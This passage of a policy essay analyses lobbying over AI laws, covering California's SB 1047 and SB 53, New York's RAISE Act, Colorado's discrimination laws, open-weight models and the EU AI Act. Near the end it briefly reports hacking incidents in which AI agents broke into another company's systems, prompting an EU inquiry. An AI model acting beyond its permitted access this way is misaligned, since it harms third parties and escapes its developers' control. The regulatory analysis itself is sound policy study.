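| Public, uniform prices for models and computing | Nothing to do with catastrophe | Dropped |
| Identity checks on big buyers of computing power | Duplicates federal rules | Kept |
| 72 hours to report a safety incident | Distracts people who are handling it; 15 days would be better | Kept |

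This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Anthropic sent legislators its preferences in writing and the bill's text then changed. It is less clear how much of the change Anthropic caused. Calvin writes that start-ups and larger companies had both complained about the pricing rule, and that several groups had worried about the cost of a new state division. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own version, and said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

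Not every amendment favoured developers. The final text moved the start of mandatory outside audits from 2028, the date in the June text, to 2026. But it dropped a June provision that would have kept a model off the market until an auditor certified it.

Whether these changes left the public worse off depends mostly on the rule about fines. A company with a careless safety plan would not have been fined until somebody was hurt or about to be, which would be late to act against a danger such as a pandemic. Anthropic defended the changes by arguing that the science was too young for detailed rules, which it would have had to obey itself.

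### Technologists for and against the bill

*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that Geoffrey Hinton said the bill took "a very sensible approach" and that Yoshua Bengio defended it in Fortune. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* also lists Elon Musk and former OpenAI employees among the supporters. Musk was supporting rules that would apply both to his own company, xAI, which was building models large enough to be covered, and to OpenAI, which he was suing.

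Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose work helped to start the modern boom in AI, argued in the same magazine that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers. Li had founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken America's lead.

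OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill too. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted a "clear federal framework" instead of state rules, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill. Anthropic also preferred federal rules in principle, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Meta and Google opposed the bill, and Meta was especially worried about its effect on open-source releases.

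Some of the bill's supporters also had potential conflicts of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems and might have gained work from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake that summer after critics pointed out the conflict.

A legislator couldn't settle the matter by deferring to experts, because Nobel and Turing prize winners were on one side and a leading Stanford scientist was on the other. The argument that safety laws serve as a barrier to entry fits this case poorly, since most of the companies such a barrier would have protected fought the bill.

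The amendments did not end the opposition. A group of Democrats in Congress wrote in a letter that the bill still had "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. The Senate passed the final version by 29 to 9, a narrower margin than the stricter version had won there in May.

### The veto and the expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected to the bill's focus on the largest models. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system handled sensitive data or made important decisions about people. OpenAI had wanted the bill to fail, but Newsom rejected its main argument, that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

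Newsom's reasons for the veto don't fully explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. That law also covers only the largest models and ignores what people use them for, so if the focus on size had been decisive, he should have vetoed it too. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers. He had mentioned in the veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor might want to keep them there whether or not anyone lobbied him.

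Newsom also appointed a group of experts on the day of the veto. Its leaders included Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, according to California Compute, a site that supported SB 1047. Although choosing Li was a plausible way to get a milder law, the group's June 2025 report called for public disclosure of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, under the motto "trust but verify". It also warned against relying on a compute threshold alone.

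### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener wrote SB 53 along the lines of the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
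|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million for the main duties |
| Harm addressed | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required and published | Required and published | Required and published |
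| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Liability for harm | Reasonable care, with damages | No new liability | No new liability |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
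| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The largest reduction was in the fines. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, compared with up to $1 million under either of the newer laws.

New York's original bill was closer to SB 1047. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law drops the ban and cuts the fines by 90%. Hochul kept the 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's. She also created a state office to oversee the law, and the office's registration portal opened in November 2026. The public will not see the incident reports because the law exempts them from public records requests (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes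 the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

A draft of SB 53 also included outside audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had planned to require them from 2030, to give auditors time to set up in business, but the legislature dropped the requirement before the bill passed. It also tightened the draft's definition of a catastrophe, which had been more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Illinois has since passed a frontier-model law that requires an independent audit every year, according to the Taiwanese news service SUN Media. The law takes effect in 2027.

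Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates," many of which Anthropic had listed in its own letter. OpenAI was less supportive and asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. SB 53 gives Anthropic much of what it had requested in 2024. Developers write their own safety plans, the state can punish them for misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and they normally have 15 days to report an incident.

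Anthropic had also proposed that a company with a substandard plan should share liability if a catastrophe followed. SB 53 creates no such liability. In that respect, the law is weaker than Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, had been willing to accept, so it didn't simply adopt Anthropic's proposals. Companies that opposed all such laws, and a governor who had already used his veto once, probably influenced it more than Anthropic did.

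Disclosure laws now have support well beyond the groups that sponsored SB 1047. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination, SB 24-205, in May 2024. The law required companies that made or used "high-risk" AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company using such a system also had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's effects every year.

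Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", and set up a group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Technology companies warned that firms would avoid doing business in the state. The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and later that year postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

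In April 2026 xAI sued, arguing that the Colorado AI Act was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case, as Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) recounts. The state's attorney general agreed with xAI to hold off enforcement, and a federal court approved the agreement. In May the legislature voted overwhelmingly to replace the law.

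| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision | Software that "materially influences" one |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk programmes and yearly assessments | Yes | Dropped |
| Notice that a company is using the software | Yes | Yes |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal to a person | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, review by a person |
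| Liability when several companies are at fault | Each can owe the full amount | Each owes its share |
| Chance to correct a violation before enforcement | None guaranteed | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Maximum fine | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new law moves the focus from the technology to its effects on people. This is partly right, because people whom a company rejects will get an explanation and can ask for a human review. But an explanation of one decision rarely reveals discrimination. Suppose a hiring program rejects 30% of white applicants and 45% of equally qualified Black applicants. A rejected applicant might be told, accurately, that the program gave them a low score for "career stability". Somebody has to compare the two groups to find the gap, and the new law no longer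 requires anyone to do so. Colorado's civil-rights laws still apply to such a program, but a victim would have to discover what it did in order to use them.

Lobbying then turned to the detailed rules. At a hearing in October 2026, groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted duties to start at least 12 months after the rules are final, and a narrower test of when software influences a decision. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also acknowledged that the state had made several changes in response to the Chamber's September letter. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules at the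 same stage.

The attorney general kept the start date of 1 January 2027 but said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". At the beginning of December 2026, Colorado had no AI discrimination law in operation, because the first law never took effect and the second had not yet started. The state may be unable to enforce the second law even in January. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended because of xAI's case. The court's order also covers the replacement law, and protects companies from action over anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

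### Why the two kinds of law fared differently

In both California and Colorado, legislators started with a duty to prevent harm and ended with a duty to disclose information. Industry opposed the stronger version each time and got much of what it wanted. California's weaker law has been in force since January, while Colorado's has not yet taken effect. On this evidence, the law on catastrophic risk fared better, but two or three laws are a small sample.

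One likely reason is the number of companies affected. SB 53's main duties fall on perhaps a dozen developers, most of which had already published safety plans. Colorado's law applied to thousands of employers, banks, insurers and hospitals, few of which had ever assessed their software for bias. A law that requires large companies to continue what they are already doing meets less opposition. This fits poorly with Stigler's theory, in which a few companies with a lot at stake should be the most effective opponents. Colorado's opponents were numerous, but they already had chambers of commerce and trade associations to organise them.

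California's SB 53 also had the support of Anthropic, which campaigned for it. No large AI developer did the same for Colorado's law. Musk backed SB 1047 in 2024, but his company went to court against Colorado's law in 2026. He may sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster and that anti-bias rules do harm, but whatever his reasons, his influence favoured preventing disasters over preventing discrimination.

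Some causes had little to do with companies. The Trump administration opposed Colorado's law on ideological grounds and had singled it out in the December 2025 order on state laws. Polis already disliked the law's complexity when he signed it. Discrimination is also harder to legislate on than frontier models, because it has competing statistical definitions and a bias assessment must suit everything from mortgages to nursing jobs, while rules for frontier models can be based on counts of deaths or of the operations used in training.

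Other fairness rules have survived. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's privacy regulator has written its own rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Both build on existing civil-rights or privacy law, which may have made them easier to defend than a new system of duties. There is also no sign that concern about catastrophic risks crowded out Colorado's law. The state's legislators worked on discrimination for nearly three years and passed no law on frontier models in that time.

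### Open weights and SB 1047

Developers of open-weight models feared, among other things, that SB 1047 would require them to be able to shut a model down, which a company can't do to copies that others have downloaded. Early drafts were confusing about such copies. They required a developer to be able to stop every copy that it controlled or that was on a computing cluster's machines. They made an exception for some licences, but the California Chamber called that exception "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

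The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to modified and unmodified copies "controlled by a developer", but still listed the original model without that condition. The bill that passed in August added the condition there as well, so it did not require a remote off switch in anything a developer had given away.

Liability for modified models was harder to settle. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, or train it further on new examples, which can remove its safeguards. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone else had used 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations to retrain it, 30% of the threshold for a new model. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could vouch for a model after so much retraining by others. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI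 had said that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which come to about 200,000 tokens.

13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 65,000,000

A user could therefore start to change a model with one 65-millionth as much text as it was trained on. Most such changes are harmless, but nobody could test all of them in advance.

In August Wiener added a rule that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model had no duties under the bill. Anthropic had suggested a similar threshold. The rule protected start-ups and academics who adapt other people's models, which answered part of Li's criticism. It helped companies such as Meta much less, because they would still have had to assess what others might do with their weights. Another amendment did help Meta, by making clear that a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm.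 A developer would not be liable, for example, if a criminal could have built a weapon just as easily without its model.

The remaining burden came more from the technology than from the drafting, because a company that publishes its model's weights has fewer ways to take reasonable care.

Opponents could also point to a July 2024 report in which the NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence on what open models add to the risks people already face, and to be ready to act. A letter sent to Wiener the following week, which House Science Committee Democrats published, cited the report. The report was fair support for caution, but it addressed a slightly different question, since Wiener proposed to apply one standard of care to every very large model, not to forbid open weights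 as such.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid most of the dispute because neither law bans the release of open-weight models. Developers of such models above the threshold must disclose their safety practices and report incidents.

### The case for and against openness now

Open-weight models have stayed close behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

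In 2024 Meta was the leading defender of open release, but its chief executive has since become more selective about it. OpenAI, which had kept its main language models closed since 2019, published the weights of two models in August 2025. Chinese companies now make the strongest open models, and some Americans who worry about China want fewer open releases, to avoid helping Chinese developers, while others want more, so that the rest of the world doesn't build on Chinese models. A company's position on openness seems to follow its business interests fairly closely, which is a reason to judge the arguments separately from the people who make them.

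Competition is the strongest argument for openness. A start-up that can run a free model on its own machines doesn't depend on the prices or rules of a few large suppliers. Researchers can also study an open model's inner workings and repeat one another's experiments on a version that won't change. Openness also lets outsiders scrutinize a model. A civil-rights group, for example, can run a million invented loan applications through it to look for bias, without asking the developer's permission. California's Assembly committee likewise said that outsiders can't examine the inside of a closed model.

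However, users can remove an open model's safeguards, and no one can recall the model once it is released. The committee gave deepfake pornography and targeted propaganda as examples of misuse, so the objection concerns deployment harms as well as catastrophes. The inability to recall a model also weakens the federal agency's advice to wait for evidence, because the model may be on thousands of computers by the time the evidence arrives.

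The small gap in capability supports both sides' arguments. Open models are good enough to compete with closed ones and to support serious research, but dangerous abilities also soon spread beyond a few companies. With a gap of six to seven months, if a closed developer discovers a new hacking ability in its model in January and restricts access, anyone can download a model with a similar ability by July or August. That is enough time to repair a good deal of software, but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat.

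A state can do little about this by itself. California can fine Meta or Amazon, but it would struggle to enforce a safety plan against a company in Beijing that posts its weights online. Strict state rules on open release would therefore fall mainly on American developers, whose best open model is already about three months behind the best Chinese one. This argument against state limits is stronger than it was in 2024, when Meta's models were among the best open models.

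## Case history: the European Union and the United Kingdom

An American state has little power over a foreign AI developer, but the European Union can keep a model out of a market of about 450 million people. The EU's AI Act covers everything from hiring software to frontier models. The United Kingdom has no comparable law, although it held the first international summit on catastrophic risk from AI.

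### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft set stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing borrowers and some police work, companies would have to check training data for bias, keep records and let people oversee the system. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which people can use for many different tasks.

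This left a gap, because a recruitment firm that built a screening tool on GPT-3 would have to answer for bias in the tool, but only OpenAI knew what text the model had learned from. In the first half of 2022 France chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and drafted rules that put some of the duties on the model's developer. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and the best-known open letters about AI catastrophe came a year later. Warnings of catastrophe therefore can't explain why the EU first took up general-purpose models, though they may have affected the rules it later wrote.

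### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in June 2022, according to records Perrigo obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). That September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper in which it welcomed the law's aims and asked for four main changes.

| OpenAI's request | Its reason | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | The draft denied an exemption to companies with reason to expect misuse, so it rewarded those that didn't look | Separate duties for general-purpose models |
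| Keep realistic generated text and images off the high-risk list | Labelling rules could deal with them | Off the list, with labelling rules |
| Allow safety updates without a new assessment | Assessments would delay fixes | Allowed for changes planned in the first assessment |
| Limit the hiring and education categories to tools that affect decisions | Drafting a job advert or an exam question carries little risk | Exemption for tools that don't materially influence a decision, unless they profile people |

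OpenAI got most of what it wanted on three of the four points. Officials had its written requests before the changes, which is good evidence that OpenAI wanted them and had a way to reach officials. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the changes, because Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a model to a risky use. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its comments. Its first objection was also sound, since a law that penalises a company for studying misuse will lead to fewer such studies.

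The paper contains nothing about bioweapons or loss of control. It shows that OpenAI's early lobbying in Brussels relied on the usefulness of its products. Eight months after the paper, Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained to Perrigo that companies ask for regulation and boast of their safety work, then refuse to have that work made compulsory. The contradiction is real but smaller than it looks, because a company can consistently want licences for a few future models and object to high-risk status for every use of GPT-3.

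### Mistral and its former minister

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all developers of "foundation models", its term for powerful general-purpose models. Governments with start-ups of their own to protect resisted most strongly. Mistral AI, a French developer, was two months old at the time of the vote. Its co-founders included Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, who held shares in the company and advised it on public affairs until February 2024.

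Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes close contact between these companies and their governments. O helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies called the Act a threat to Europe's competitiveness. Representatives of Mistral and of another start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, then wrote that he had been able to say something one week and see the state announce something based on it the next, though his remark doesn't mention the AI Act. In Germany, the developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers asked the government to regulate uses of AI but not models, and Germany adopted that position.

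Talks between the Parliament and the Council broke down on 10 November, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts. Eight days later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act, with no sanctions at first. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter rules for the most powerful models.

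Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued against such rules in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). He compared a model to an engine and to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though criminals write malware in it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later used the engine comparison to argue the opposite, noting that governments set safety standards for car engines so that an engine doesn't have to be checked again in every type of car that uses it. The institute's argument is stronger, because a company that builds on a model often can't inspect how the developer trained it, whereas anyone can read the specification of C. But Mensch's argument has some force for a weak model, which adds little to what a user could do without it.

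### Did O change France's position?

As a minister in 2022, O said that Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules then differed from America's. Under oath before a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, he said his views had not changed "one iota", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He said he had always favoured regulating uses of AI, and that the rules on models themselves, which he disliked, had entered the draft AI Act only in September 2023. But the June 2023 letter he helped to start already criticised the European Parliament's rules for foundation models.

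He also told the inquiry that developers need authorisation to train a model above a certain size. The Act requires them only to notify the Commission. When the inquiry's rapporteur asked which articles caused problems, he couldn't recall. O now runs a company that sells AI educational products to parents. He said the high-risk rules, including those protecting children, did his business no good, yet he regretted their postponement. Because this went against his own interests, it is easier to believe that he sincerely distinguishes between models and uses.

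Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Cédric O's Mistral shares earned him €23 million and that France's public ethics authority, the HATVP, had barred him from lobbying former colleagues or owning shares in technology companies. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) set narrower restrictions. For three years, O could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him, certain of their staff, or the ministries responsible for the economy and digital affairs. He also could not buy into a company that he had supervised, contracted with or made decisions about as a minister. Mistral didn't exist while he was in office, so that condition probably didn't cover it. The restrictions don't mention officials in Brussels or the president, who is not a member of the government under French law, so an adviser could have spoken to the president without breaching them. The HATVP opened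 a file on O in 2024, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024), but this is not a finding of wrongdoing.

France and Germany had their own reasons to side with Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Macron had promoted French start-ups for years, and an internal German memo of April 2023 recommended making the economy ministry "visible" in AI. Italy signed the joint paper too, although neither company is Italian. Most likely, the start-ups gave sympathetic governments a specific demand and the arguments for it. Without them, the governments would probably still have worried about competitiveness, but might not have chosen to fight over foundation models.

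The appeal to European independence became less persuasive in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Some members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been acting as a front for Microsoft. The overlap justifies the question, but Mistral had enough to gain from lighter rules to lobby for them on its own behalf.

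### What the governments won

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess a model's risks | Every developer of a foundation model | Nobody, under the Act itself | Developers of models with "systemic risk" |
| Risks to fundamental rights | Part of every assessment | Left to codes of conduct | Part of the definition of systemic risk |
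| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three governments lost on the main point, because the Act sets binding rules for models and backs them with fines. They did reduce the number of developers that must assess risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 met this threshold, so the presumption did not cover Mistral's models. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", which shows that the company could accept the outcome but not that it had determined it.

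An EU researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies wanted a higher compute threshold and a wider exemption for open-source models. The final Act's threshold is a tenth of the one that California and New York later adopted, so companies had little success on that point. They did better on open-source models, because the Parliament's text gave these the same duties as other foundation models, whereas the final Act partly exempts them.

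The changes weakened protections for fairness more than protections against catastrophic risk. For most models, they removed a general duty to look for threats to people's rights, but they kept the duties on the most capable models. The companies that brought this about spoke of innovation and European champions, and some were openly sceptical of catastrophic risk. Tallberg and colleagues report that European businesses generally supported mandatory requirements in the Commission's 2020 consultation. That support helped campaigners much less once a specific requirement threatened individual companies.

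### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how, which a voluntary Code of Practice supplies. Developers can show that they comply with the law by signing the Code and using it as evidence, or they must show this in some other way. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, models trained with more than 10²³ operations fall under rules on transparency and copyright, while the Code's safety chapter applies only to those above 10²⁵.

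The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The chairs of the safety groups were Yoshua Bengio; Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Developers also had separate workshops. After the third draft, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil-society groups and for businesses that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Companies thus had more direct access to the drafters, but they did not write the code themselves, whereas they appear to have written the White House accord of 2026.

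The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI rejected the copyright chapter and signed only the one on safety, which was consistent with Musk's earlier support for California's bill on catastrophic risk.

### Did human rights become optional?

The drafts partly support the charge by Birhane and colleagues that the Code's human-rights protections became optional.

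| Version | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Place of discrimination and other rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Large-scale discrimination on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; weapons; loss of human oversight; manipulation; illegal discrimination | Discrimination on the main list, other rights on a secondary one |
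| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; weapons; loss of control; manipulation | All on a list that companies could choose to consider |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | Companies must consider them, then decide whether any is a systemic risk |

The third draft made assessing discrimination optional, although some critics date the change to the second. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* lists discrimination among the risks that signatories still had to treat as systemic. The final Code took a small step back towards the critics' position by requiring signatories to compile a list of possible risks that covers fundamental rights, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes. "Optional" is therefore too strong for the final version. In practice, though, a developer can consider discrimination, conclude that its model poses no systemic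 risk of it, and do nothing more, which it can't do with biological weapons.

The critics included Lazaro Cabrera, Harris and Caroli, who called the drafters' logic faulty in *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. Two of them belonged to the Code's working groups, and the third had helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer. Campaigners listed practical consequences in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group (CDT (2025)). For example, outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had chosen to identify, and a business building on a model might get no information about the other risks.

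The drafters gave two reasons, which CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes. The first was the Act's definition of systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Help with designing a pathogen is probably specific to those models, but discrimination arguably isn't, since a small, old model used to screen tenants can result in Black applicants being rejected just as easily as a new one can. The second reason was that other laws deal better with threats to rights.

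The legal argument is respectable but incomplete, because the same definition also mentions a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights. Reach can turn ordinary bias into something systemic. Suppose an applicant applies for ten jobs, and each employer's software has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting that person. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is

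0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. One could reply that this danger comes from a model's popularity, which has little to do with how capable it is. The Act's wording leaves room for both readings.

The chairs' own priorities do not easily explain the change, because the same chairs had twice put discrimination on the main list, although Bengio is among the best-known people warning about catastrophe and an expert with that view might well put discrimination second. Comments from companies or from the Commission's lawyers could plausibly have caused the change between December and March. Not all of industry wanted a list dominated by catastrophe. In its response, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, objected to the list of selected risks and wanted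 developers to concentrate on more immediate concerns.

The chairs' account of the final text suggests another motive, keeping the rules narrow enough to be strict. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted the text on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the compute threshold and urged the Commission to update it. They also asked for whistleblower protections and for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, a request that companies trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to make.

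### The Digital Omnibus

The drafters' second reason, that other laws protect people's rights, soon looked weaker because some of that protection was to come from the Act's own rules on high-risk systems, which cover hiring, credit, education and policing. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

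| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The new dates appear in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which The National Law Review published in July 2026.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, saying the requirements were unclear and overlapping. Sweden's prime minister and the Polish government also favoured a delay. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose report on competitiveness was influential in Brussels, called for a pause on the high-risk rules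 that September. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was attacking European technology regulation in general.

The Commission at first said there would be no pause, then proposed one in November 2025. Its main justification was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. A bank, for example, can't easily prove that its lending software meets an unfinished standard. That is a good reason for some delay, but it doesn't settle how long the delay should be, and digital-rights groups feared that the Commission was using this justification to weaken the law.

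The companies got only half of what they asked for, because the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, took effect on schedule in August 2025. Europe postponed most of its rules on discrimination while its rules on catastrophic risk went ahead. As in California and Colorado, the number of companies affected explains this better than any campaign about catastrophe. The safety chapter applies to perhaps a dozen developers, but the high-risk rules apply to thousands of employers, banks and public bodies. People rejected by a biased program before December 2027 can still rely on European equality and data-protection law, which apply whether or not AI was involved, but they will find it harder to prove their case without the records the Act would have required.

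One harm from everyday products instead gained priority. In January 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. The Parliament and national governments then amended the Omnibus to add a ban the Commission had not proposed. It covers AI apps that undress people in photographs without their consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement that month, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Legislators can evidently act fast on a deployment harm, even in a law meant to reduce burdens on business, when the victims are visible and few companies will defend the product.

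### Enforcement from August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum under California's frontier law.

On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over hacking incidents that both companies had disclosed. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If a court agreed, the EU would have little power over dangerous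 tests done before a model's release, even though it could regulate the model once it was on sale.

The reported investigations suggest how companies' disclosures affect which problems regulators pursue, though they don't look like favours from a regulator captured by industry. A developer knows when its model has broken into another company's system and can tell the authorities, but nobody gets a similar alert when thousands of employers' programs reject older applicants. The Commission has also acted on deployment harms, opening a case in January against Musk's platform X over Grok's images, but it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

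### Bletchley and its advisers

The British government started from almost the opposite position to the EU's. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed no new AI law. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, including fairness. Catastrophic risk was a minor theme in the paper.

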